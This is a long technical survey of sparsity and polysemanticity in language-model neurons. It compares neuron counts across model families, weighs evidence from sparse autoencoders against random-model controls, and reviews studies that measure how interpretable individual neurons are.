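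In all four dense families, larger models used a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number would have stayed constant only if the share had fallen to about 1 percent.

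| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase | Approximate increase per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 1.5-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |

Gemma's twentyfold increase is so large partly because its largest model is 100 times the size of its smallest, while Granite's is only four times the size. The last column adjusts for this using the models' nominal sizes. After the adjustment, the differences between families are much smaller but do not disappear.

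inneratom-ai is a little-known group, and this was its first post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The group asked for criticism, particularly from Goodfire. As of early December 2026 the post had no comments, and nobody seems to have published a reply. The overlap with earlier work is therefore useful as a check. Szatkowski and colleagues used task accuracy instead of loss and found that Gemma 3 27B needs 25.9 percent of its neurons, close to the 21.5 percent that inneratom-ai reported.

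inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues had studied. Counting the shared expert, their rule keeps 18 percent of the active neurons. This is more than necessary, because the rule keeps every neuron in that expert whether or not the model needs it. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping only 12 percent of them gave the same rise in loss. Goodfire's figure of 92.2 percent was therefore too high as the share of all active neurons that the model can do without, but the fairer count still puts that share at 88 percent.

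A limit of 2.9 percent may not be equally strict for small and large models. *Q-Sparse* (2024) trained models with only a fixed share of their activations switched on, and found that the loss followed

`L(N, S) = E + A(S) / N^a`

where `N` is the number of parameters, `S` is the imposed sparsity, and `E` is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove. More sparsity makes `A(S)` larger, which increases the removable part of the loss by the same factor at every size.

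Suppose that `E` is 1.7, and that a small model has a loss of 2.7 and a large one a loss of 2.0. A level of sparsity that increases `A` by 10 percent adds 0.1 (3.7 percent) to the small model's loss and 0.03 (1.5 percent) to the large one's. Only the large model stays within the limit, although sparsity has raised the removable part of both losses by the same 10 percent. The law describes models trained under the restriction and may not hold when researchers switch neurons off afterwards. If it does hold, the choice of limit explains some of the fall in the share. The number of neurons would also rise even faster than reported, because large models would keep more neurons under a limit as strict for them as for small ones.

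### What the router contributes

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models often look very selective, because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. inneratom-ai found that they look this way only when measured on the tokens the router sends to their expert. A router can make neurons look selective by sorting the tokens. If it sent only punctuation to one expert, every active neuron there would look like a punctuation neuron, even one that would have responded to many other tokens.

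To test this, the group sorted the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar items, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of the selectivity in these models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand and does not show that the neurons have narrower meanings.

The group has not repeated the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In that model, the router's choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the router may explain less of the selectivity. Tigges and colleagues also counted a neuron's functions by comparing circuits, a method that does not depend on how many distinct tokens activate the neuron.

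*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that specialization by subject lies mainly in which neurons are selected within the experts. This is compatible with the router result because the two findings concern different kinds of selectivity. For example, a router could choose experts by word, sending "bank" to the same expert in every text, while different neurons inside that expert respond depending on whether the text is about finance or rivers.

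Szatkowski and colleagues found that the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, are themselves sparse. Their critical sparsity was higher than that of dense models and varied little between tasks. Larger mixture-of-experts models can still use more neurons per token. inneratom-ai found this in the larger of two Granite models, mainly because it had more layers.

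### More training data

The share of neurons a model needs also depends on how much text it has learned from. Luo and colleagues' finding that the share falls toward a limit in ReLU models and rises toward one in SiLU models comes from two fitted curves:

`ReLU: A(D) = exp(−c D^k + b) + A_0`

`SiLU: A(D) = A_0 − c / D^k`

Here `A` is the share of neurons that the model needs, `D` is the number of training tokens, and `A_0` is the limit with unlimited data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each model. The limit hardly depended on model size. A later ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on almost 800 billion tokens, had a limit of 6.5 percent, close to the limits of the smaller models.

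These results are the main evidence against the idea that the share generally falls as models get larger. They may be compatible with the results from Gemma, because Luo and colleagues compared estimated limits, whereas Szatkowski and colleagues and inneratom-ai measured finished models. Smaller models approached their limits faster, so if a small and a large SiLU model have the same limit, the large one will be further below it after the same number of tokens per parameter and will look sparser. Developers often train their small models on many more tokens per parameter, which would widen the gap. It is unclear how much of the fall in Gemma this explains. The number of neurons needed would rise in either case, since a constant share of a larger model is a larger number.

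Newer results for squared ReLU are consistent with the ReLU curve. *BitSparse* (2026) found that the share of zeros in a 162-million-parameter model rose quickly from about 50 percent to 82 percent during training. In the fully trained 8-billion-parameter model Nemotron-H-8B, the share averaged 92.7 percent and was at least 91.8 percent in each of 256 batches of text.

The evidence on gated models is less consistent. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from about 1 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. A small set of MLP neurons gradually came to dominate the total estimated effect on the loss, and the set did not stabilize until fairly late. This looks like growing sparsity, but it can occur alongside what Luo and colleagues found, which is that SiLU models need more of their neurons as training goes on. If the strongest 1 percent of neurons become ten times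 more influential and the rest become slightly more useful, a few neurons will dominate the total, yet removing the others will do more damage than before.

The direction of change can also reverse during training. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on an artificial task involving graphs. Activity became more concentrated in the most active 5 and 10 percent of dimensions early in training, then spread out again. The researchers suggest that the model had begun to distribute useful information more broadly.

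A model may come to use fewer neurons for one skill even if it does not become sparser as a whole. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counted the neurons that account for half of a grammatical effect at different points in the training of Pythia models. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from 555 to 83, then 42, then 21, and rose to 31 at the end. When the count fell, most neurons in the smaller set were already in the larger one, so the model seems to have narrowed an existing group instead of switching to a new one.

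Neurons can change roles even when the level of sparsity is stable. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranked the neurons inside each expert of OLMoE by importance throughout training. The correlation between rankings was 0.94 for neighboring checkpoints but only 0.34 for the first and last. The neurons often changed rank even when the router kept sending tokens to almost the same experts. A description of a neuron's role early in training may therefore be wrong by the end.

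### Faster models and longer explanations

Engineers can run a model faster by skipping the computation for neurons it doesn't use, but the savings are usually much smaller than the share of unused neurons suggests. A gated MLP layer performs three matrix multiplications of about equal size, and computing every neuron's exact activation requires two of them. Skipping half the neurons then saves only half of the third multiplication, or one sixth of the total. The model in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* saves the same fraction, 16.7 percent of the multiplications in its experts.

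To save more, software has to predict which neurons will matter before computing them. Szatkowski and colleagues estimate that this makes models about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast in practice. Models with ReLU can speed up much more. Luo and colleagues ran their 2.4-billion-parameter model 4.1 times as fast with software that exploits sparsity as with software that computes every neuron.

The share of neurons a model uses is much less useful for explaining what the model did, partly because the total may include neurons that never fire. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained models with a penalty on neuron activity, and at the recommended strength more than 30 percent of neurons did not fire during an entire training step of about a million tokens. A model with 9,000 neurons that never fire and 1,000 that fire on every token is 90 percent sparse, but anyone explaining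 a prediction would still have to consider all 1,000.

Larger models use a smaller share of their neurons, but their predictions are still harder to explain completely because each one involves more neurons. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 230 hours to study the neurons that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token. The largest model would take almost 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

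Part of the increase may be due to the larger models' better predictions. Each Gemma model had to stay within 2.9 percent of its own loss, and the largest model's loss is much lower than the smallest's. If the largest model were allowed to predict as badly as the smallest, it might need far fewer than 286,000 neurons, perhaps even fewer than 14,000. Comparing the models at equal loss would show whether larger models need more neurons to predict equally well or only to predict better.

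Few people need a complete explanation, however. Someone who asks why a model chose "are" instead of "is" can ignore the neurons that don't affect that choice. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behavior on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. If circuits like this stay small as models grow, the rise from 14,000 to 286,000 neurons will matter little for questions about a single behavior. It will matter more to anyone who wants to rule out an unexpected influence on a prediction, because that influence could come from any neuron outside the circuit.

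## What sparse dictionaries show, and whether the sparsity belongs to the model

Counting neurons is useful only if neurons are sensible units to count. From 2023 on, many interpretability researchers assumed they were not, and looked for sparsity in directions that combine many neurons. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of such directions and uses only a few of them to represent each token. Researchers train the autoencoder to be sparse in this way, so it is hard to tell whether the model is too.

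### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run text through a finished language model and record one layer's activation vector `x` for each token. An encoder then computes how active each dictionary entry is:

`f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)`

A decoder rebuilds the vector from the active entries:

`x' = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ...`

Here `e_i` is the direction that entry `i` reads, `d_i` is the direction it adds, and `b_i` and `c` are constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimize

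`L = |x − x'|^2 + λ (sum over i of f_i |d_i|)`

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and researchers choose its weight, λ. The penalty includes the length `|d_i|` because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every `f_i` and doubling every `d_i`, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

A lower error usually requires more active entries. Suppose two entries have perpendicular directions of length one, and `x` contains one with strength 3 and the other with strength 0.4. For an entry of strength `a`, the loss is lowest when `f` is `a − λ/2`, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 1, the best activations are 2.5 and 0, and the squared error is 0.41. With λ at 0.2, they are 2.9 and 0.3, and the squared error is 0.02. The weaker penalty reduces the error and doubles the number of active entries, although the model's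 activation vector is the same.

Some later designs have no sparsity penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* most active entries on each token and sets the rest to zero, so researchers choose the number of active entries directly.

The dictionary usually has many more entries than the vector has dimensions, so many combinations of entries can produce the same vector. Preferring combinations with few active entries narrows the choice, but finding the sparsest one exactly is computationally intractable in general. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worried that stronger methods might recover features that the model cannot access. They chose an autoencoder partly because it resembles an MLP layer and should be about as good as the model at recovering features.

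### From one layer to a production model

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed in October. The Anthropic team trained a transformer with one layer and 512 ReLU neurons, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries, which the researchers called features. They examined a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely.

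In this study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, while the median interval of a feature's activations scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The rater, one of the researchers, saw examples from the whole range of each unit's activations and did not know whether a unit was a neuron or a feature. The sample was small, at 162 features and neurons. An automated test on more units gave a smaller gap. Claude used a description of each unit to judge which tokens the unit made more likely, and was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 percent.

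One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was only 25 percent among the feature's weakest activations and 98 percent among its strongest. Bricken and colleagues found a similar feature in a second model trained from different random weights, and the correlation between the two features was 0.91. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the researchers noted that languages are good candidates for sharing a neuron because they seldom occur together. However, detecting non-English text could also be a single broad function of the kind Cammarata describes. Another neuron in the model is harder to explain that way because it responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and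 Korean text.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and when the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

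The residual stream has no neurons, so the study could not show directly how many features share one. The researchers instead compared a sample of features with the neurons in all earlier layers. For 82 percent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also found neurons much less interpretable than features, by inspection and in automated tests.

The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it occurred in text. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

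Others soon built dictionaries for GPT-4 and for open models such as Gemma and Llama. Researchers grew more doubtful of these dictionaries when they tried to use them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. Probes built on autoencoder features lost their apparent advantage in many settings when compared with stronger alternatives.

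### The number of active features

Templeton and colleagues found that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in all three of their dictionaries. This is weaker evidence than it seems that Claude uses few of its features at a time, because the dictionaries differed greatly in size and many features in the larger ones were dead (they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens). The last column shows the share of working features that would be active if exactly 300 were active in each dictionary.

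| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Working features | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 0.029% |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 0.011% |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 0.0026% |

By this calculation, the largest dictionary makes Claude look about eleven times as sparse as the smallest one, although the model is the same. A different λ would also have changed the figure of 300, so that isn't a fixed property of Claude either. Dictionary size also affected what counted as one feature. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones.

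The number of active features can therefore show that one model is sparser than another only if the reconstructions are equally accurate. Suppose researchers train dictionaries of the same size on two models and adjust λ until both leave the same share of the variation unexplained. If one dictionary then uses 50 active features per token and the other uses 100, the first model's activations have a sparser description. The difference might still come from the text, which contains many rare words and subjects regardless of how the model processes it.

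### Dictionaries for random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the apparent structure remains when the model has learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. An AI model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each description, the researchers highlighted tokens in a text and had the AI model judge, using the description, whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

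In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in small models, which agrees with an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues. They had shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many features for single words and others they couldn't make sense of.

In another control, Heap and colleagues used a trained model but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. The scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that the describable features depend on each token having a consistent vector. A random network that receives the same vector for a token each time can pass on enough information for an autoencoder to identify the token. Since most tokens are rare, an autoencoder can obtain sparse, easily described features from the text alone.

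Training still changed what the features responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if the model combined words into more abstract concepts. In random models, later-layer features still responded to only one or a few tokens. This is evidence that trained models contain more than word detectors, but it doesn't show whether training made the models sparser. In their main experiments, the researchers fixed the number of active features at 32 for both trained and random models.

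In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the directions `d_i` stayed fixed at random values. Another version let them change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A third had a random encoder. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model's knowledge.

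The version with the 0.8 limit is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the limit leaves a lot of room to learn. The results are strong evidence that the usual scores cannot show that a dictionary is sound, but weaker evidence that its directions are arbitrary.

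The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When the features varied in frequency, as they do in text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

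This result also limits the case against the superposition account. The data were sparse sums of features, yet most of the dictionaries got the features wrong, so a poor dictionary does not show that a model lacks sparse features. Dictionaries are most likely to miss rare features, which the superposition account expects to share neurons, so they are least reliable for the features that matter most for testing that account.

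Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence for the same reason. In a weekend experiment, StefanHex grouped activations with k-means clustering and replaced each one with the average of its group. This explained 72 to 87 percent of the variation, about as much as basic autoencoders but less than better ones. K-means assigns each token's activation to exactly one group, so it explains most of the variation without treating activations as sums of several features.

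If dictionary features exist in the model, separately trained autoencoders should find the same ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another independently trained autoencoder. The features that reappeared reliably carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. But reproducibility alone cannot show that the language model's training created a feature, because a common word could produce the same detector every time.

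There is also a theoretical argument that the model itself must be sparse. In an exchange on *Alex Gibson's Shortform*, one participant saw no reason to think that a model uses only a few features on each pass. Another replied that the known ways for a layer to carry out more computations than it has neurons work only if few of those computations are needed at once. This is a good reason to expect sparsity in models that compute this way, but researchers dispute whether real models do.

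### What the reconstructions leave out

If an autoencoder's dictionary captured everything the model uses, the model should work just as well when researchers replace its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates that inserting a leading autoencoder at a single layer usually lowers performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The best result Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth, from the GPT-4 autoencoder with 16 million features. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several autoencoders, whose errors may add up.

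Papers often report a figure that looks much better, called the loss recovered:

`loss recovered = (loss with the layer zeroed − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer zeroed − original loss)`

In an example from a reply to Bushnaq, the original loss is 2, the dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 3, and setting the activations to zero raises it to 13. The dictionary therefore recovers 10/11 of the loss, or about 91 percent. Yet a rise from 2 to 3 means that the model gives the correct next word, on average, only about 37 percent of the probability it gave before. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

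In the one-layer model, the 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79 percent of the loss, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5 percent. These figures are somewhat easier to interpret because the researchers zeroed only the MLP layer, so each is a share of what that layer contributes. Bricken and colleagues warned that each further gain would probably need more features than the last, because so many features are rare.

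The part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct could consist of rare features it was too small to include, or of activity that is not sparse. A larger dictionary should keep reducing the error if the cause is rare features, but should eventually stop helping if the activity is not sparse. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites earlier work that found some of the error does not go away. This is a reason to doubt that a sparse sum of directions can describe everything in the activations, though a better training method might still reduce the remaining error.

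### Separating concepts

Dictionary features can be useful even if their sparsity comes from the method. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared how well individual units in a model and in its autoencoder distinguish concepts. For each unit, they collected activations on texts about different concepts and measured how much the distributions differ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

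On texts covering 14 topics, Gemma-2-2B's own units scored 0.405 on average, compared with 0.621 for the features of an autoencoder with 16,000 entries and 0.680 for those of one with 65,000. The autoencoders also scored higher on the four other datasets. The researchers call the model's units neurons, but they are coordinates of the hidden state, not neurons of an MLP layer. Since the residual stream has no privileged basis, there was little reason to expect its coordinates to separate concepts well.

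A unit can also score higher just because it fires rarely. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a 1 to any unit whose activations all come from a single concept, so a unit that fired at random on just one of 1,400 texts about 14 topics would score 1 without having learned anything. The smaller autoencoder had 116 active features at a time, or about 0.7 percent of its dictionary, and the larger one had 93, or 0.14 percent. Part of the larger one's higher score could therefore come from its features firing less often.

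The study's experiments on removing concepts don't have this problem. The researchers weakened activations according to how likely they were to belong to the unwanted concept, then measured how much the model's accuracy fell on that concept and on others. Weakening the autoencoder's features was more precise than weakening the model's coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers switched units off completely, the autoencoder was more precise in only 19 of 40. The dictionary seems to separate concepts better, but many of its features still respond to more than one concept, at different strengths.

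### Features during training

Partly trained models are a better comparison than random ones for testing whether training produces sparsity, and Méloux and colleagues include them among their recommended baselines. But separate dictionaries for each stage of training would have different entries, so researchers would have to work out which entries correspond.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders, which are autoencoders that share one dictionary of features across several versions of a model, here taken from different stages of training. Each feature reads from all the versions together but has a separate output direction for each. If a feature doesn't exist at some stage, the sparsity penalty shrinks its direction there almost to zero, so the direction's length indicates how strongly the feature is present. As a check,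 the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect the features at each stage, and these made fewer errors where the directions were longer.

They applied the method to 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to the end of training at step 143,000. Some features existed from the start, as the results from random transformers would suggest, and then gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted. Features that respond to the previous word mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognize a repeated sequence and help continue it mostly came later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

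Before step 1,000, the models learned little more than how often words and pairs of words occur, and their loss came close to the lowest possible for a model that knows only those frequencies. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) found that features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M appeared, disappeared and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1 percent of training than later. That period covers 1,430 of 143,000 steps, which fits the turning point that Ge and colleagues observed.

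These studies are good evidence that training creates new features, but they do not show that models become sparser. The penalty still affects how many features are active, and the balance between penalty and error can shift as training changes the size of the activations. In the earlier example, the autoencoder left out any feature weaker than λ/2. If training doubled every activation and changed nothing else, features with original strengths between λ/4 and λ/2 would now pass that threshold, and the model would appear less sparse. Researchers can prevent this by rescaling the activations, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude.

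Ge and colleagues also tracked how features share dimensions. They used a measure that Elhage and colleagues had applied to small networks, the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself, and summed it over all features. The total fell early in training and then rose, reaching about 70 percent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. They take this to mean that the initial features are compressed to make room for new ones. The measure reflects overlap between features, not how rarely they occur, and the total includes only features in the dictionary. It was lower for Pythia-6.9B, probably because that model's crosscoder had a third as many features.

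Other methods can follow individual features but have the same limitation. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2024) trained a continuing series of autoencoders to study how features form and how their directions drift. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also estimated how much each feature affects the model's output, which helps to separate features the model uses from those merely present. To find out whether sparsity grows, researchers would have to hold reconstruction error constant and compare the number of active features at each stage of training. They would then need random-weight versions of the model to tell how much of the result comes from the text.

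### Whether concepts are directions

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that each concept corresponds to one direction, and that a longer vector in that direction means more of the concept. If this is wrong, a dictionary could split one concept into several features, and counting the active ones would reveal little about the model.

Days of the week are the best-known counterexample. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle. One can describe day *k* by the two coordinates

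`(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))`

Adding days then means moving around the circle, so three days after Saturday is Tuesday. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for these calculations. A dictionary could give each day its own direction, but evenly spaced neighbors would overlap by about 0.62, far more than the slight overlaps that superposition allows. Seven separate entries would also leave out the order of the days, which the calculation depends on.

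The two descriptions differ in sparsity. When a text mentions a day of the week, the description with one entry per day has one of its seven entries active, while the description using the circle's coordinates nearly always has both coordinates nonzero. Both describe the same activations, so we can't use the activations to determine which level of sparsity is correct.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, partly defend the seven-entry description. If the model used the whole circle, moving an activation steadily around it should change the output steadily. When they did this with an early-layer activation in Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The model was also least sensitive to small changes near the seven days, and low sensitivity is typical of the activations that ordinary text produces.

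Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the space between two days represents the time of day, as Engels and colleagues had suggested. Naming an hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation toward the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while pushing it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven distinct states that happen to lie in a circle. That makes weekdays much less of a problem for dictionaries, though the order of the days remains unexplained. Weekdays are already separate words, so a continuous quantity might give a different result.

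Bushnaq describes a problem that arises even if every concept has its own direction. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the furriness direction to work out whether someone with allergies is at risk. One can write the activation as one animal out of a thousand or as a mixture of fifty attributes, but adding the two descriptions would count everything twice. If a dictionary lists the animals, computations that depend on attributes will look complicated, and vice versa.

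A commenter objected that an elephant in this example is only its usual attributes, so the attributes are the real features. Bushnaq replied that some parts of the model still respond specifically to the elephant direction, and that nobody could recognize those parts from a list of attributes. The example is hypothetical, and Bushnaq only guesses that such cases are common. If they are, a layer can be sparse for one computation and dense for another using the same activations.

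Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the assumption more directly. According to Olah, if features behave as directions, combining two concepts should correspond to adding their vectors, and a concept's strength should correspond to its vector's length. Hewitt found exceptions to both by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. A single direction steered a model toward four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending on which of four lengths Hewitt gave the vector. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered toward a different task, but whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

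Defenders can reply that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt found them by optimizing for the desired effects, and such a search may find directions that the model never uses when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt anticipates this reply and argues that vectors from autoencoders, or from averaging activations, are not obviously more natural, and that optimized vectors steer better. Anyone who thinks that naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

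The challenge is fair, and the weekday experiments suggest one possible definition. A vector could count as natural if adding it produces activations like those from real text. Gupta and colleagues found that activations from real text cluster around the seven days, and that the model's behavior changes abruptly in the empty space between them. If adding Hewitt's vectors also moves activations into empty regions, the sudden switches between tasks would reveal little about how the model represents concepts in normal use. If it produces activations that occur in ordinary text, the objection to linear features is much stronger. Even then, as Hewitt acknowledges, some concepts could still be directions, though the experiments count against assuming that all of them are.

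Successful steering is also weaker evidence for linear features than it once seemed. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used autoencoders to break steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into features. If a vector works because it points in its concept's direction, the matching feature should be among the most important, but it was in the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases. Either the vectors work without pointing in the concept's direction, or the autoencoder's dictionary has the wrong direction for the concept.

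## How often one neuron carries unrelated concepts

Researchers have also measured polysemanticity in neurons directly, without first training a dictionary, and their results differ widely. By one count in GPT-2, only about one neuron in 100 is readable on its own, whereas Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in only about one case in 100. Much of the gap arises because some researchers looked at the text that makes a neuron fire, while others looked at what the neuron then adds to the model's output.

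### What makes a neuron fire

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues started from known features and searched for neurons that detect them. They labeled text for more than 100 features in ten categories, including the language of a passage, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a person. They then trained probes on the neuron activations of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use at most *k* neurons from one layer. If a probe with *k* = 1 detects French text reliably, a single neuron carries that information, but if the probe needs ten neurons, the information is spread across them. The paper calls a representation sparse when a few neurons are enough to detect one feature, regardless of how many neurons are active on a token.

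They scored each probe by its precision, the share of its detections that were correct, and its recall, the share of true cases that it found:

`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

Suppose a text collection has 1,000 French passages, and a neuron fires on 900 of them and on 300 non-French passages. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 score is about 0.82. The neuron may fire on the 300 non-French passages because it is polysemantic, or because it has one meaning that is broader than French, such as Romance languages.

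The results differed by layer. In early layers, many neurons each fired on many unrelated short phrases, and only a combination of neurons represented a particular phrase, such as "social security". A combination can identify a phrase that no single neuron identifies. For example, if three neurons each fire on one phrase in 100, independently of each other, all three fire together on only one phrase in a million. The weights also suggested superposition. In small networks, neurons that share features tend to have large input weights and negative biases, and by this measure the first quarter of Pythia's layers used much more superposition than the rest.

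In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of a text, such as whether it was Python code. They said "seemingly" because a probe's results depend on the examples it has to tell apart. If a dataset contains only politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. Similarly, a French neuron that also fires on a few rare chemical names will look monosemantic unless the dataset includes those names. The researchers concluded that their method could not establish that any neuron has only one meaning.

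On average, larger models represented each feature with fewer neurons, but this did not hold for every feature. Some gained a dedicated neuron as the models grew, others split into more specific features, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern. Splitting can make a probe's score misleading. If a small model has one neuron for French and a larger model has separate neurons for French nouns and French verbs, a one-neuron probe for French does worse on the larger model, even though its neurons are more specific.

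In an OpenAI project, Bills and colleagues (2023) started from the neurons instead. They had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, write an explanation of the neuron, and then predict from that explanation alone how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. They counted only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable.

The low figure is best read as a measure of how well GPT-4 could describe neurons in 2023. It does not show that the other 98.3 percent mix unrelated concepts, because a neuron also scores low if GPT-4 explains it poorly or if the neuron responds to something simple that its activating passages do not make obvious.

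*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a similarly low figure for GPT-2, based on the neurons' roles. It found 27 neurons that could be read individually and classified about 3,040 as entangled. According to the paper, the 27 are readable because they control how the model routes its processing, while the entangled ones encode knowledge distributed over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that knowledge is distributed this way, but they don't agree that this makes the neurons unreadable.

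### What a neuron adds

A neuron adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream whatever makes it fire, so Shone and Dunlap asked what that vector does to the model's output. The older method is the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by `W_U`, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had used it to find interpretable concepts in the output vectors of MLP layers. But the logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in the middle of the model as at the end, and later layers may transform it.

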